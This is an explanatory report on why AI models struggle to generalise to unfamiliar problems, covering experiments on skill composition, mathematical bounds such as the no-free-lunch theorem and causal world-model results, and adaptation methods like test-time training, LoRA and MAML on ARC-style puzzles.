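A third explanation is that models do well on problems that resemble many cases in their training data and badly on problems that resemble few. *Deep Learning with Python* claims that a language model's success depends only on how familiar a problem is, not on how complex it is. This is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders can't inspect their training data.

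Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, got around this by training small models from scratch on an artificial language. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Their tasks combined two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA.

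The models got every step and answer right on combinations of operations from their training data. In one test, the training data included every pair of operations except one, moving the first letter to the end twice. When given that pair, the models wrote the right intermediate steps every time but reached the right answer in only 0.01% of cases. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often by adding or dropping letters to get back to four.

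The models improved rapidly when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned them on data that included the missing kind of problem, even at a share of about 0.015%. This fits the idea that the failure came from a gap in the data. It also shows that the word "mirage" in the title is stronger than the experiment can support. With only two operations, there are four possible pairs, so the training data did little to make the models learn the operations as separate parts. However, the team saw similar trends when it fine-tuned larger models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on the artificial tasks.

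Zhao and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the average error. If errors run from 0 to 1, it is

test error ≤ training error + 2Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

Δ measures how far the two distributions differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the limit is at least 1, which even a model that always fails would satisfy. Δ is 1 for combinations that never appear in training, so a model could fail on all of them without exceeding the limit, but the formula doesn't predict that it will.

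A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. Most people would consider moving a letter twice very similar to what the models had practised. If researchers call a problem unfamiliar only because a model got it wrong, then thin coverage in the training data doesn't explain the failure. They need to measure similarity before the test.

### Combining skills the model already has

Training data is sparsest for combinations of skills. A hundred skills can form 10,000 ordered pairs and a million ordered triples, far too many for the data to include enough examples of each. People often understand new combinations without seeing examples of them. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) points out that someone who understands "turn left and run" and "walk and jump twice" will also understand "jump twice and turn left".

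In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how well skills learned through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems transfer to other problems. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 1,000 problems at a time. After training on easy logic puzzles, its accuracy rose by 61 percentage points on puzzles of the same difficulty and 53 points on harder ones. But when they trained it on two skills separately, its accuracy on problems that needed both usually rose by no more than about 6 points. For example, training it to find common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials did not make it any better at finding common divisors of polynomials.

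Sun and colleagues also gave the model problems that looked familiar but needed a new strategy. Its accuracy on these often stayed at zero. On problems about the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy by 56 points where the usual method worked, but lowered it from 70% to 40% where that method didn't work. Thin coverage doesn't explain that drop well, because the model could solve most of those problems before training. Training seems to have strengthened one method and weakened others.

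*OMEGA* also reports that four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, fell to near zero on the most complex problems. Those results are now out of date, but the experiments on combining skills are still informative about training. However, their problems required more than joining two known procedures. Finding a common divisor of two polynomials, for example, also required extending the idea of a divisor from numbers to polynomials.

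*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used combinations that need no such insight. A single task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might start with that insertion, then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The team trained one copy of a model with 4 billion weights on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of steps.

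Training on sequences of operations improved performance on both sequences and single operations, while training on single operations improved those but helped little with sequences, especially when insertions and deletions were mixed. The gap was widest on tasks where the model had to merge results from several branches. On these tasks, the copy trained on single operations performed each operation nearly perfectly, but its accuracy on the whole task soon fell to almost zero as the tasks got longer.

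Some of this loss occurs because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 30 steps without a mistake only 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55% of the time. But the copy trained on sequences was about as accurate on single operations and did far better on sequences, so it must have learned something more. It had practised using the result of one operation in a different one, which the other copy never had to do.

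Researchers disagree about how many examples of combined skills a model needs. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if earlier training had included some chains of two, even though the model already had every separate skill. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with a 2025 study that found reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

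*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) gives more support to learning the parts first. A model with 1 billion weights that learned the basic skills and then practised combining them through reinforcement learning scored 36.9% on a zero-shot test, where memorised patterns were of little use. A copy that learned directly from worked examples of combined problems scored 10.5%, although it did better on more familiar problems. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) compared types of practice during reinforcement learning. Practice on single functions raised accuracy on new four-step problems by 10 percentage points, to 14.8%, and practice on three-step problems raised it much more.

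Once a model has learned to combine skills, it can often solve longer or differently arranged problems than those it trained on. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4% in a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58.5% to 78.4% in one with 30 billion. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their models could handle more numbers than in training and use arrangements they had not practised. They learned balanced expressions such as (2 + 3) × (4 + 5) early, but still had trouble with those nested to the right, such as 2 + (3 × (4 + 5)).

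These results suggest that models can learn from examples how to combine skills and then extend what they learned, so the failures look more like a gap in training than a fixed limit. But the models are small, and most of the tests extended a kind of combination they had been trained on.

### Predictions without rules or causes

A model can also predict well without learning the rule behind the data. *Deep Learning with Python* gives addition as an example. People add column by column, carrying digits as needed, and this procedure works for numbers of any length. The book argues that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes, because it estimates answers from similar sums instead of learning the exact procedure. According to the book, neural networks are chains of smooth transformations, which suit recognising images but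 not exact, step-by-step logic.

In the best experiment on this question, a transformer predicted orbits accurately without learning the law of gravity. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to shift each letter along the alphabet and then move the first letter, and tested them on the reverse order. The models' intermediate steps were always wrong, but their answers were always right because both orders give the same result. Anyone who checked only the answers would have concluded that the models could follow the new instructions.

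Failing to learn causes is particularly risky when people use a prediction to choose an action. Suppose an ambulance service's records show that patients who got two ambulances died more often than those who got one. Dispatchers send two to the most serious cases, so a model can use this pattern to predict deaths accurately. But if the service uses the model to decide how many ambulances to send, it may recommend one, because patients who got one survived more often. The right choice depends on how sending a second ambulance would change the same patient's chance of survival. A theorem links robustness to this kind of causal knowledge.

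This explanation applies better to a network that answers immediately than to a system that writes out its working. A language model that adds column by column only has to get single-digit sums and carries right, and one that can run code doesn't have to do the addition itself. According to the book, larger models had made no progress on these problems, but it predates the 2026 results in which GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into short sets of rules. A system may be able to use explicit rules in its notes even if its weights don't contain them.

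### Weights that stay fixed after training

A model with frozen weights loses what it works out during a task unless something stores it. The clearest evidence that this loss hurts performance is how much GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score rose when its harness kept the model's reasoning.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) point out in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that when a harness adds every step to the model's input, the input grows longer and less like the model's training data. The model may then make mistakes on parts of the task that it could easily solve if given them separately.

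Researchers tested a harness called a Recursive Language Model, which keeps long material outside the model's input. The main model writes code to inspect the material, divide it up and send small pieces to separate language model calls, then combines the answers. Each call still receives something short and familiar, even if the whole task is far longer than any in training.

The team trained a model with 30 billion weights on short tasks, with and without this harness, then tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. Without the harness, higher training scores often didn't carry over to the longer tasks. With it, scores on long tasks closely followed training scores. The harness therefore has to control how much stored information the model sees at once, as well as store it.

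The fact that a model's weights are fixed can't explain why it fails at tasks such as moving a letter twice, where a single question contains everything it needs. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee improvement either. In *OMEGA*, further training lowered scores on matrix problems by 30 points.

### Training towards the test

Developers also have an incentive to train systems on tasks that resemble well-known tests. This training raises scores, but the skill may not extend beyond those tasks. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that passing a test can't show whether a system used a general method or one that works only on that test.

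In one of his examples, someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chequered board of 64 squares and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the two missing squares had the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so covering the board is impossible. Only the second method also settles the question immediately for much larger boards.

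Developers can patch known failures in the same narrow way. *Deep Learning with Python* reports that early versions of ChatGPT said 10 kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, apparently repeating the answer to the familiar question about one kilo of each. Developers later corrected that answer, and the book claims that more than 25,000 people work full time on supplying better answers for training. It also claims that small changes to corrected questions still cause errors, but it reports no experiment on how often. Better evidence comes from Cognizant's small model, which trained only on ARC data and did well on the first ARC-AGI test but poorly on the second.

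Training towards a test explains why a high score can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere, but not why the skill fails to transfer. Such training can also have broader benefits. In *Composition-RL*, practice on two-part problems raised scores on three-part problems and on standard mathematics tests. If developers train for enough different tests, they may teach something general.

### A defect of learned systems, or gaps that developers can close?

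Critics of current AI attribute these failures to the same defect. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, models can't construct a new method when no pattern from their training data fits. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls them broad but shallow and argues they don't generalise reliably to new circumstances. Roitblat adds that people do the hardest part of the work, which is turning a vague problem into one with a clear goal and a known set of moves. On this view, more data and larger models will extend the range of familiar problems but won't remove the defect.

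Zhang and colleagues make the strongest case for the opposite view, that many failures occur because developers use capable models badly. In their experiments, training with the recursive harness carried over to different subjects. After learning to find texts with similar writing styles, the system got better at finding analogous mathematics problems, and after learning to sort questions by type, it got better at identifying spam in texts four times as long. Both gains were larger than those of the model without the harness. They also trained a 27-billion-weight model on easy artificial tasks that imitated parts of harder ones, and its results on a set of difficult benchmarks improved by 26.9% on average.

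Critics could reply that people designed the harness, and that it suits problems that divide into small, familiar pieces. The researchers also chose pairs of subjects that shared this structure. Someone facing an unexplained control panel has no such division to start from. Still, the model learned through reinforcement learning how to divide the tasks, so people did not supply all the structure.

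Models now appear able to solve some problems without a close match in their training data. Small models have learned to extend combinations beyond those in their examples, and rising ARC-AGI-3 scores also suggest this ability, unless practice on similar games explains the rise. It is still plausible, though, that models rarely find a new kind of strategy unless training has prepared them for it. *OMEGA* supports this for a model with 7 billion weights, but that is weak evidence about frontier models.

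Researchers could compare the two views by inventing several new classes of problem and giving a model good notes and tools. The table shows what each view predicts.

| Test | A defect of learned systems | Gaps in data, memory or harness |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts at a new class | Poor, even on problems people find easy | Good if familiar skills are enough when combined |
| After a few hundred training examples | Better on close variants only | Better on longer and rearranged problems too |
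| A tenth new class, after training on nine others | Needs about as many examples as the first | Needs far fewer examples |

The most revealing result would be how many examples the model needs to learn the tenth class, because patching failures one at a time would raise scores on the first nine without making the tenth any easier to learn. But supporters of the data view could explain away a failure by saying that the model needed still broader training, and critics could explain away a success by saying that the class wasn't really new. To prevent this, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to measure similarity to the training data and how many examples the model may use.

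## Do mathematical results rule out general transfer?

A proof that learned systems can't transfer skills broadly would make these experiments unnecessary. Three sets of mathematical results bear on whether such a proof is possible. The best known is the no-free-lunch theorem, which some researchers cite as a limit on general-purpose AI.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the ambulance service's demand forecast uses only whether a shift is at night, whether it is raining and whether it is at the weekend. There are then eight possible inputs, each with one right answer, "extra crew" or "normal crew". The records cover every input except the two for rainy nights. In the six they cover, weekend shifts needed an extra crew and weekday shifts didn't.

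The obvious rule is to send an extra crew at weekends, whatever the weather. Another rule fits the records equally well: send an extra crew at weekends when it is dry and on weekdays when it rains. The table shows how many of the two missing answers each rule gets right for each of the four possible combinations of correct answers.

| Rainy weekend night | Rainy weekday night | Weekend rule | Opposite on rainy nights |
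|---|---|---|---|
| Extra | Normal | 2 | 0 |
| Extra | Extra | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | Normal | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | Extra | 0 | 2 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 |

Any other predictor also averages one out of two, because any answer it gives for a missing case is right in exactly two of the four rows. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, credit Wolpert and Schaffer with the general result that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no labelling problems, every learner is right on 50% of the cases it has not seen. Another version of the theorem holds that for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly and a different learner would do perfectly.

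The average treats all four rows as equally likely. In a world like that, the past would contain no information about the future, and people couldn't learn from experience either. If the first row instead has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, the weekend rule gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.6 answers right on average, and the opposite rule gets 0.4.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the real world favours some rows in this way, because real data contain patterns that a short program can describe. Random data almost never do. Of all possible lists of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, at most about one in 500,000 (2⁻¹⁹) can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the list. But when the team used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, most of the sets of labels shrank well below their original size.

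A learner biased toward simple patterns can therefore do better than average on real problems, and neural networks seem to have this bias. The team turned tables of data about subjects such as flight delays and advertising clicks into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained small image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted the labels well, although the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random weights, tended to produce simple sequences.

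A mathematical limit connects simplicity with generalisation. If a short program of K bits can describe a model, and the model has training error E on n examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error on new cases from the same distribution is at most about

E + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits will have an error rate at most 5.9 percentage points higher on new cases than in training. For a model that needs a million bits, the formula does not rule out any error rate.

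The same reasoning weakens the idea that a person must choose a special learner for each problem. A program could try 100 million models on 20,000 examples and keep the best. By the formula, its score on those examples would then be within 2.4 points of its score on new ones, with 99% probability. (Goldblum and colleagues give 3.4 points, apparently because they left out the 2 in front of n.)

All this shows that one kind of learner can learn many subjects, but not that it can carry a skill from one subject to another. The team trained the image networks afresh on each table. A preference for simplicity can also make transfer fail, since "cow if there is grass" is probably a simpler rule than any description of a cow's shape. And transformers can't use every simple pattern, because they do a limited amount of computation per input and many short algorithms need more steps.

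The theorem gives little support to Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialised AI, because a learner that specialises in simple patterns could still cover a huge range of subjects.

### A limit on error in a new domain

The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't mention how similar the new cases are to the old ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one domain will do well in another where labelled data are scarce or missing. Their bound for yes-or-no questions is, in outline,

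new error ≤ old error + d/2 + λ

The old error is how often the classifier is wrong in the domain it learned from. The divergence, d, measures how different the inputs are in the two domains. Any two rules the learner could have chosen disagree on some fraction of the inputs in each domain, and the largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is d/2. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the two domains that any single rule can achieve.

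Suppose the forecast is wrong on 5% of shifts in the first city and is then used in a second. One possible rule calls for an extra crew only at weekends, and another also calls for one on every weekday night, so the two disagree only on weekday nights. If these make up 10% of shifts in the first city and 30% in the second, the rules' disagreement rates differ by 20 percentage points. If no other pair of rules has a larger difference, d/2 is 20%. The best single rule for both cities is wrong on 1% of shifts in the first and 2% in the second, so λ is 3%. The forecast's error in the second city is therefore at most 5% + 20% + 3% = 28%.

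The proof compares the forecast with that best single rule:

1. In the first city, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 5% + 1% = 6% of shifts.
2. In the second city, they can disagree on at most 20 points more, or 26%.
3. The best rule is wrong on 2% of shifts there, so the forecast is wrong on at most 26% + 2% = 28%.

Engineers can estimate d without knowing any right answers in the second city, because they only need to count disagreements between rules, but estimating λ requires some of those answers. Suppose the second city has the same pattern of shifts, but its records use 0 for "extra crew" and 1 for "normal crew", the reverse of the first city's codes. The inputs match, so d is 0. But any rule that is right about a shift in one city is wrong about it in the other, so every rule's two error rates add up to 100%, and λ is 100%.

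More unlabelled records can't show whether the codes were reversed, because the records would look the same either way. If those were the only two possibilities, one labelled record would be enough to tell which was true. Ben-David and colleagues also studied how to combine a few labelled examples from the new domain with many from the old one.

The bound may also help explain why making two domains look alike to a model sometimes does harm. If a method for aligning the model's internal features removes information needed for the right answer, d falls but λ rises. This could be why the alignment method in Yao and colleagues' tests improved predictions of hospital deaths but made land-use classification worse, though nobody measured λ in those tests.

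An upper bound on error doesn't predict failure. The forecast could have an error of 4% in the second city without contradicting a bound of 28%. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cows from camels in photographs taken on grass, then is tested on photographs taken on sand. The rules "always cow" and "cow if there is grass" always agree on the first set and never agree on the second, so d/2 is 100% and the bound allows any result. Yet a classifier that uses the animals' shape could get every photograph right. Zhao and colleagues' bound for chain-of-thought reasoning has the same weakness.

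Large neural networks make this worse because they can represent more rules, so it is more likely that some pair of rules behaves very differently in the two domains, even if the network would never choose either rule.

### Why coping with every change requires causal knowledge

The bound takes the classifier's rule as given. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead asked what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions as its environment changes.

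In an earlier example, 12.5% of emergency callers mentioned breathlessness, and 24% of those were having a heart attack. Suppose the share who mention breathlessness rises to 15%. If it rose because heart attacks doubled, the probability that a caller who mentions breathlessness is having a heart attack rises to 40%. If it rose because smog made other callers short of breath, that probability falls to 20%. To use news of either change, the agent must know that heart attacks cause breathlessness and not the reverse, but the old records show only that the two occur together.

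Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal network, in which the probability of each variable depends on its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, for instance by fixing its value. A mixture of interventions applies one with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent receives a description of the change and makes a decision without further training. Its regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible expected score. Richens and Everitt prove that if the regret is small after every such mixture, an observer can work out an approximate causal network from the agent's decisions alone. The network covers everything that affects the score, and for small regret its errors shrink in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal network can find decisions with low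 regret.

The proof uses the thresholds at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an observer wants to know p, the probability that a shift will be busy if the city holds a football match. The observer sees only the agent's decisions but knows that an extra crew gains 3 points on a busy shift and loses 1 on a quiet one.

- If the match takes place, the expected gain from an extra crew is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1.
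- If something forces the shift to be quiet, the gain is −1.
- If the match takes place with probability q and the forced quiet shift happens otherwise, the gain is q(4p − 1) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1.

The gain is zero when q = 1/(4p). The observer raises q from 0 and notes when the agent starts to ask for an extra crew. If that happens at q = 0.5, then p is 0.5. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 points might switch anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, which would put p between about 0.45 and 0.56. (If p is below 0.25 the agent never switches, and the observer has to mix in forced busy shifts instead.)

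The observer then repeats the process for a cancelled match. If the probability of a busy shift doesn't change, matches don't affect demand, even if busy shifts coincided with matches in the old records. With enough questions of this kind, the observer can reconstruct the whole network.

The theorem applies only to agents that do well after every mixture of a large class of interventions on every relevant variable, including combinations that will never occur. A real forecast only has to stay accurate under the changes its city goes through, and might need only a small part of the network. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes need less causal knowledge. They also exclude some finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable affects the spread of the score but not its average.

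Their proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the environment. This holds for forecasting demand but not for dispatching ambulances, where the choice of ambulance affects what happens to the patient. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose decisions do change the environment.

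*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the method needs unlimited exact answers from the agent. It also raises the question of whose concepts the recovered model would use, since an alien mind might divide the world into variables that people couldn't translate into their own.

The theorem implies that no learner can guarantee low regret after every change if its training data fit two causal networks that call for different decisions after one of those changes. This limit comes from the data as much as from the learner, and records from places where someone has already made the change can remove it.

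### World models in agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goal. By a world model they mean estimates of P, the probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. Their agent handles goals with up to n successive steps, and its success rate on each is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate every P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

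√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.02 for n = 1,001. An agent that can pursue longer plans must therefore have learned more accurate probabilities.

Here, too, the observer asks either-or questions. Suppose a control works with an unknown probability. The agent can reach its goal by pressing a left button and then having the control work at most k times in 100 tries, or by pressing a right button and then having it work more than k times. If the control works 70% of the time, a good agent switches from right to left near k = 70 as k rises.

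Richens and colleagues also prove an exception for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can always choose the best action without its choices revealing any of the probabilities.

A world model in this sense is modest, because it only has to estimate what comes next. The transformer that predicted orbits could do that without having learned the law of gravity. The theorem proves that the agent's choices contain the information in such a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues also show that pursuing new goals in the same environment takes less causal knowledge than coping with changes to the environment.

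Its assumptions leave out much of what makes adaptation hard. The probabilities never change, so it doesn't cover a bridge closing. Every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible mistakes, such as one that kills a patient. It also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and never chooses at random.

Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can only partly observe. The proof by Richens and colleagues requires the agent to do well on each of a small set of test goals, while *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance over such a set. Richens and colleagues had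 already found signs that an average might be enough. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, they could recover accurate probabilities even though their agents failed completely on some goals.

Nayebi also identifies two limits. First, even perfect knowledge of what each action tends to do doesn't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Second, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent has learned distinctions that its goals never test. An agent that does well on a set of dispatch goals must have learned what those goals require, but they may not require it to know anything about power lines.

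### What the theorems leave possible

In all of these results, two possible worlds can agree on everything a learner has seen and still differ in the right answer to the next question, as with the rainy nights, the reversed codes and the breathless callers. No learner can be right in both worlds, so none can transfer its skills to every conceivable situation.

Broad adaptation in the actual world requires only situations that share structure and a learner disposed to find it. An ambulance dispatch program that has learned to reason about travel times and urgent jobs can use that skill to dispatch repair crews, but knowing only where heart attacks tend to happen wouldn't help. The theorems don't limit how many real situations share structure in this way, and people's ability to learn many trades suggests that a great many do.

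A learner can also gather evidence about which world it is in. The reversed codes defeat any learner that must forecast correctly from the first shift, but not one that can check its first few results and adjust. Richens and colleagues conclude that when an accurate model can't be learned in advance, an agent will need to keep learning as it acts, and that how fast it can interact with its environment limits how fast it can learn. The amount of feedback it needs depends on what it already knows and how it learns, and the theorems don't show that current systems are close to the best possible in either respect.

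## Which methods make systems adapt better?

Engineers can change what a system knows before it meets a new situation and how it learns during one. The simplest methods change only the model's input and leave its weights alone. Others change the weights, use more varied training data, or replace part of the neural network's work with a search for explicit rules.

### Examples and notes in the input

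In-context learning needs little preparation beyond a few good examples. To switch a language model from dispatching ambulances to dispatching repair crews, engineers could put ten past faults in its input, each with the crew that an experienced dispatcher sent, and then add the new fault. The model calculates the probability of every possible next word from the whole input, so the examples change its answer.

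In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of putting examples in the prompt on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied tasks such as closing brackets and recommending films. A Llama model with 8 billion weights got 40.9% right with no examples and 50.5% with ten. Adding examples takes almost no work to set up, but it makes every input longer. It suits levels one and two, because someone has to supply examples with correct answers.

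At level three nobody can supply them, but a system can still write down what it finds out. ARC Prize reports that Reki, which came second in a mid-2026 prize for open-source ARC-AGI-3 agents, updates a written reflection on the game about every ten steps. The winner, The Duck, deletes its oldest messages and keeps only its instructions and recent history, so it can play indefinitely. Its developers found that the model played worse with tools they had built by hand than when it improvised its own code.

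OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol is still the clearest measure of how much it helps to keep a record. The model's score on the public games nearly tripled once the harness preserved its earlier work. Memory doesn't guarantee such a gain. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called TELL, which keeps confirmed findings in a single file and scored 43.9% on the public games. It also lists a version of OpenClaw that has memory and tools for running code, which scored 5.2%. The two may have used different underlying models, so the gap doesn't show which way of keeping notes is better.

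A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of a test, so Chollet accepts only general-purpose settings that every customer can use (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

### Test-time training on one puzzle

Test-time training changes a model's weights for a single problem and then changes them back. Here is a miniature ARC puzzle, with one row of cells instead of a grid and digits for colours:

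1 2 0 → 0 2 1
4 0 0 → 0 0 4
0 5 6 → 6 5 0
7 0 8 → ?

The rule is to reverse the row, so the answer is 8 0 7. A system that uses test-time training would go through five steps:

1. It makes practice puzzles by hiding answers it already has. For instance, it uses the first two rows as examples and asks for the answer to the third. Three examples give three practice puzzles, or six if it also swaps the order of the two remaining examples.
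2. It makes variants by recolouring, flipping or rotating a whole puzzle. If 1 becomes 3 and 2 becomes 9 throughout, the first row turns into 3 9 0 → 0 9 3. A quarter turn makes the rows into columns and the rule into "reverse from top to bottom". The rule may change between variants, but it stays consistent within each one.
3. It trains on the practice puzzles for a short time.
4. It solves several flipped and rotated versions of the real question, turns the answers back, and submits the two most common, since ARC allows two attempts.
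5. It discards the changes to the weights and starts the next puzzle from the original model.

Step 3 would be slow if it changed every weight. Most systems instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small correction to a large table of weights W:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Here α is a constant, and B and A are thin tables, B with r columns and A with r rows. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With r = 8, B and A together contain only 64,000, or 0.4% of that, and only these change. *ARCANA* (2026), a system for ARC-AGI-2, uses r = 8 and makes 50 updates. Deleting B and A discards the update.

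With these methods, an 8-billion-weight model's score on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. Part of that gain came from the voting in step 4 rather than the weight update. Akyürek and colleagues tested the other parts separately on 80 puzzles with a smaller model. It solved 55% fewer puzzles without the variants in step 2, 38% fewer when it trained on each example by itself instead of on practice puzzles made from the examples, and 24% fewer when it used one set of weight changes for all the puzzles.

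The best version, combined with a system that searches for programs, solved about 62% of the public puzzles, slightly above the average person's 60.2%. It scored 47.5% on ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles. The team suggests that those puzzles differ more from the training data, and concedes that the base model may have seen the public ones.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that test-time training also produced the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 ARC Prize competitions. The 2025 winner, NVARC, solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle, and the next two teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%. NVARC started from the 2024 winners' method and added a large amount of artificial training data. Large commercial models have since passed all these scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past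 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The update is quick. *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) reports 12 seconds per puzzle for one model and 51 for a larger one, on a single consumer graphics card. But preparing the models on ARC-style puzzles beforehand took 15 hours for the smaller model and 98 for the larger, on a more powerful card.

Some systems need much less preparation. CompressARC, which has 76,000 weights, starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, at about 20 minutes each, and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that learns from scratch in an hour and a half. It trains on all the available examples together, with the test answers hidden. By Vakde's own measurements, it also solves 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

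All these systems were tested on new rules in a format they knew or that their designers had built in. BIG-Bench Hard is a broader test, because its tasks don't share a format and the model had no special preparation. Test-time training on the ten examples raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy rose by at least two points on 12 of the 27 tasks and fell by at least two points on two, including evaluating logical expressions, where it dropped from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that test-time training helps more with recognising patterns than with calculating step by step.

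An earlier form of the method suits level one because it doesn't need correct answers. Yu Sun and colleagues (2020) had an image classifier rotate each new photograph and train briefly to predict the rotation, which helped it adjust to damaged or unusual images before classifying them. This would not help an ambulance program detect that the right answer for a given Friday had changed.

### Weights prepared for change

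Test-time training works best when the starting weights are good ones to change. Meta-learning trains a model for that purpose. The best-known method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), by Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), uses two loops. In the inner loop, the model takes a step towards solving one task i:

θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

θ stands for the starting weights, Lᵢ for the error (or loss) on the task, ∇Lᵢ for the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and α for the size of the step. The outer loop then changes the starting weights to reduce the loss after the inner step, added up over many tasks:

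θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Suppose an ambulance program has a single weight θ, the number of minutes it adds to its travel-time estimates. The best value is 0 in city A and 10 in city B, and mistakes matter four times as much in city B. The losses are

L_A = θ² and L_B = 4(θ − 10)²

Ordinary training on both cities would produce θ = 8, which gives the lowest total loss, 64 + 16 = 80. With α = 0.1, one inner step in city A moves the weight from 8 to 8 − 0.1 × 16 = 6.4. In city B, it moves the weight to 8 + 0.1 × 16 = 9.6. After these steps, the loss is 40.96 in city A and 0.64 in city B, a total of 41.6.

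The outer loop calculates how that total changes with the starting weight. The gradient of the total at θ = 8 is 9.6, so with β = 0.1 the starting weight moves to 8 − 0.96 = 7.04. Repeating both loops brings it to 2.

| Starting weight | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (ordinary training) | 80 | 41.6 |
| 2 (MAML) | 260 | 12.8 |

MAML's starting point gives worse results than the alternative if the program never adapts, but much better results if it does. The loss in city B is steep, so a single step covers most of the distance from 2 to 10. Learning is slower in city A, so it helps to start close to the right answer there. In practice, MAML uses one batch of each task's examples for the inner step and another to measure the result.

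Finn and colleagues tested this on small photographs. Given one example of each of five kinds of object that were absent from training, the model classified new photographs with 48.7% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The method takes a lot of computation for large models, because the outer loop has to calculate how each inner step would change if the weights were slightly different.

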